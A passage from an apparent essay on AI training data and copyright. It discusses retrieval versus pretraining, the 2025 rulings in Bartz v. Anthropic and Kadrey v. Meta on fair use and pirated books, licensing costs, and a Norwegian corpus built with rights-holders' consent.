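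Retrieval also can't help if nobody has published the fact, and it can repeat an error in the document it finds. It takes more computation per question, because the system has to run a search and process a longer prompt. This extra work is mostly wasted on common facts that a model already knows. It is more worthwhile for the rare facts that produce many falsehoods, since a single reliable document may be enough, whereas pretraining usually needs several mentions.

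The operator of a retrieval system still needs permission to search and copy current text, and a site that blocks crawlers for training may block them for retrieval too. But the system can record which documents it used, so it can name them and the operator can pay for each use. An owner can also withdraw a document from the collection much more easily than from a trained model.

An answer retrieved from a newly published article may compete with the article more directly than an answer given years later by a model trained on it, because the reader may no longer need to visit the page. Harm to the market for a work is a central factor when US courts decide whether copying it is fair use. A company that replaces training data with retrieval could therefore owe authors more money, even if it needs less text.

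### Whether a benefit would justify taking text without consent

Two US rulings from June 2025 address part of this question by applying "fair use", a doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's permission. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on books was fair use. But according to passages of the ruling quoted on Willison's weblog, Anthropic had also downloaded more than seven million pirated copies and kept them even after deciding not to train on them. Alsup ruled that fair use didn't cover these pirated copies.

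In response to the argument from necessity, Judge Alsup wrote that no earlier decision had found that pirating a book was reasonably necessary for creating a language model when the developer could have bought it in a shop (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic*, 2025). Anthropic settled the case in August 2025 for about $1.5 billion, but the settlement covers only its past use of pirated works (Hogan Lovells, *Bartz et al. v. Anthropic PBC*).

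Two days after Alsup's ruling, the judge in *Kadrey* also ruled for the developer, Meta, but on the narrower ground that the thirteen authors had presented no evidence that Llama's output would flood the market with competing books. He wrote that with better evidence, training on copyrighted works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. He also rejected Alsup's comparison between training a model and teaching schoolchildren to write, because one person can use a model to produce countless competing works.

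In the *Kadrey* order, the judge also responded to the argument that companies can't do without the text. The judge called it "ridiculous" to suggest that rulings against AI companies would stop the technology, and reasoned that companies will find a way to pay for copyrighted works if the works are as necessary as they say. On this reasoning, a company's greater need for the text strengthens the case for paying for it. The court also rejected Meta's suggestion that making developers pay would harm the public interest, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's case summary, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*.

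Neither ruling depended on whether books make a model more truthful. A company that wanted to justify acquiring more text by claiming that it reduces falsehoods would have to show that it does, and that no less objectionable method could achieve the same result. The second point would be difficult to show, since training a model to abstain can cut errors sharply with no new pretraining text, and retrieval can supply many missing facts from licensed documents.

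The companies' best argument is that permission is hard to get in practice. When Meta tried to license books, it found that individual authors usually held the rights to AI training, and that no organisation could license them collectively. Publishers that held the rights often held them for only part of the world. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues cite estimates that paying the people who wrote pretraining text, even at low wages, would cost billions of dollars.

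These obstacles are serious for a university or a small company, but less convincing when Meta cites them, since it forecast revenue of $460 billion to $1.4 trillion from generative AI over ten years. Some owners are also willing to sell. Jia and Nagaraj report that the academic publisher Taylor & Francis licensed more than 3,000 journals for about $10 million, or roughly $3,300 per journal, and that Google reportedly pays Reddit about $60 million a year.

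Measuring how much a work helps a model wouldn't settle what its author should be paid. In the Norwegian experiment, fiction made the model slightly worse overall, so a scheme that paid for measured improvement would give novelists nothing. Yet the judge in *Kadrey* thought that ordinary romance and spy novels were among the works whose sales AI could damage most. A payment based on the developer's benefit may therefore be unrelated to the harm to the author.

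The Norwegian case also shows that researchers can assemble a very large collection with its owners' agreement. After seeing the results, however, several rights-holders asked to reinterpret the terms under which the base collection had used their newspapers. De la Rosa and colleagues removed those newspapers, about 1 billion of the 40 billion words, and trained new models on the rest. The new models performed about as well as the originals.
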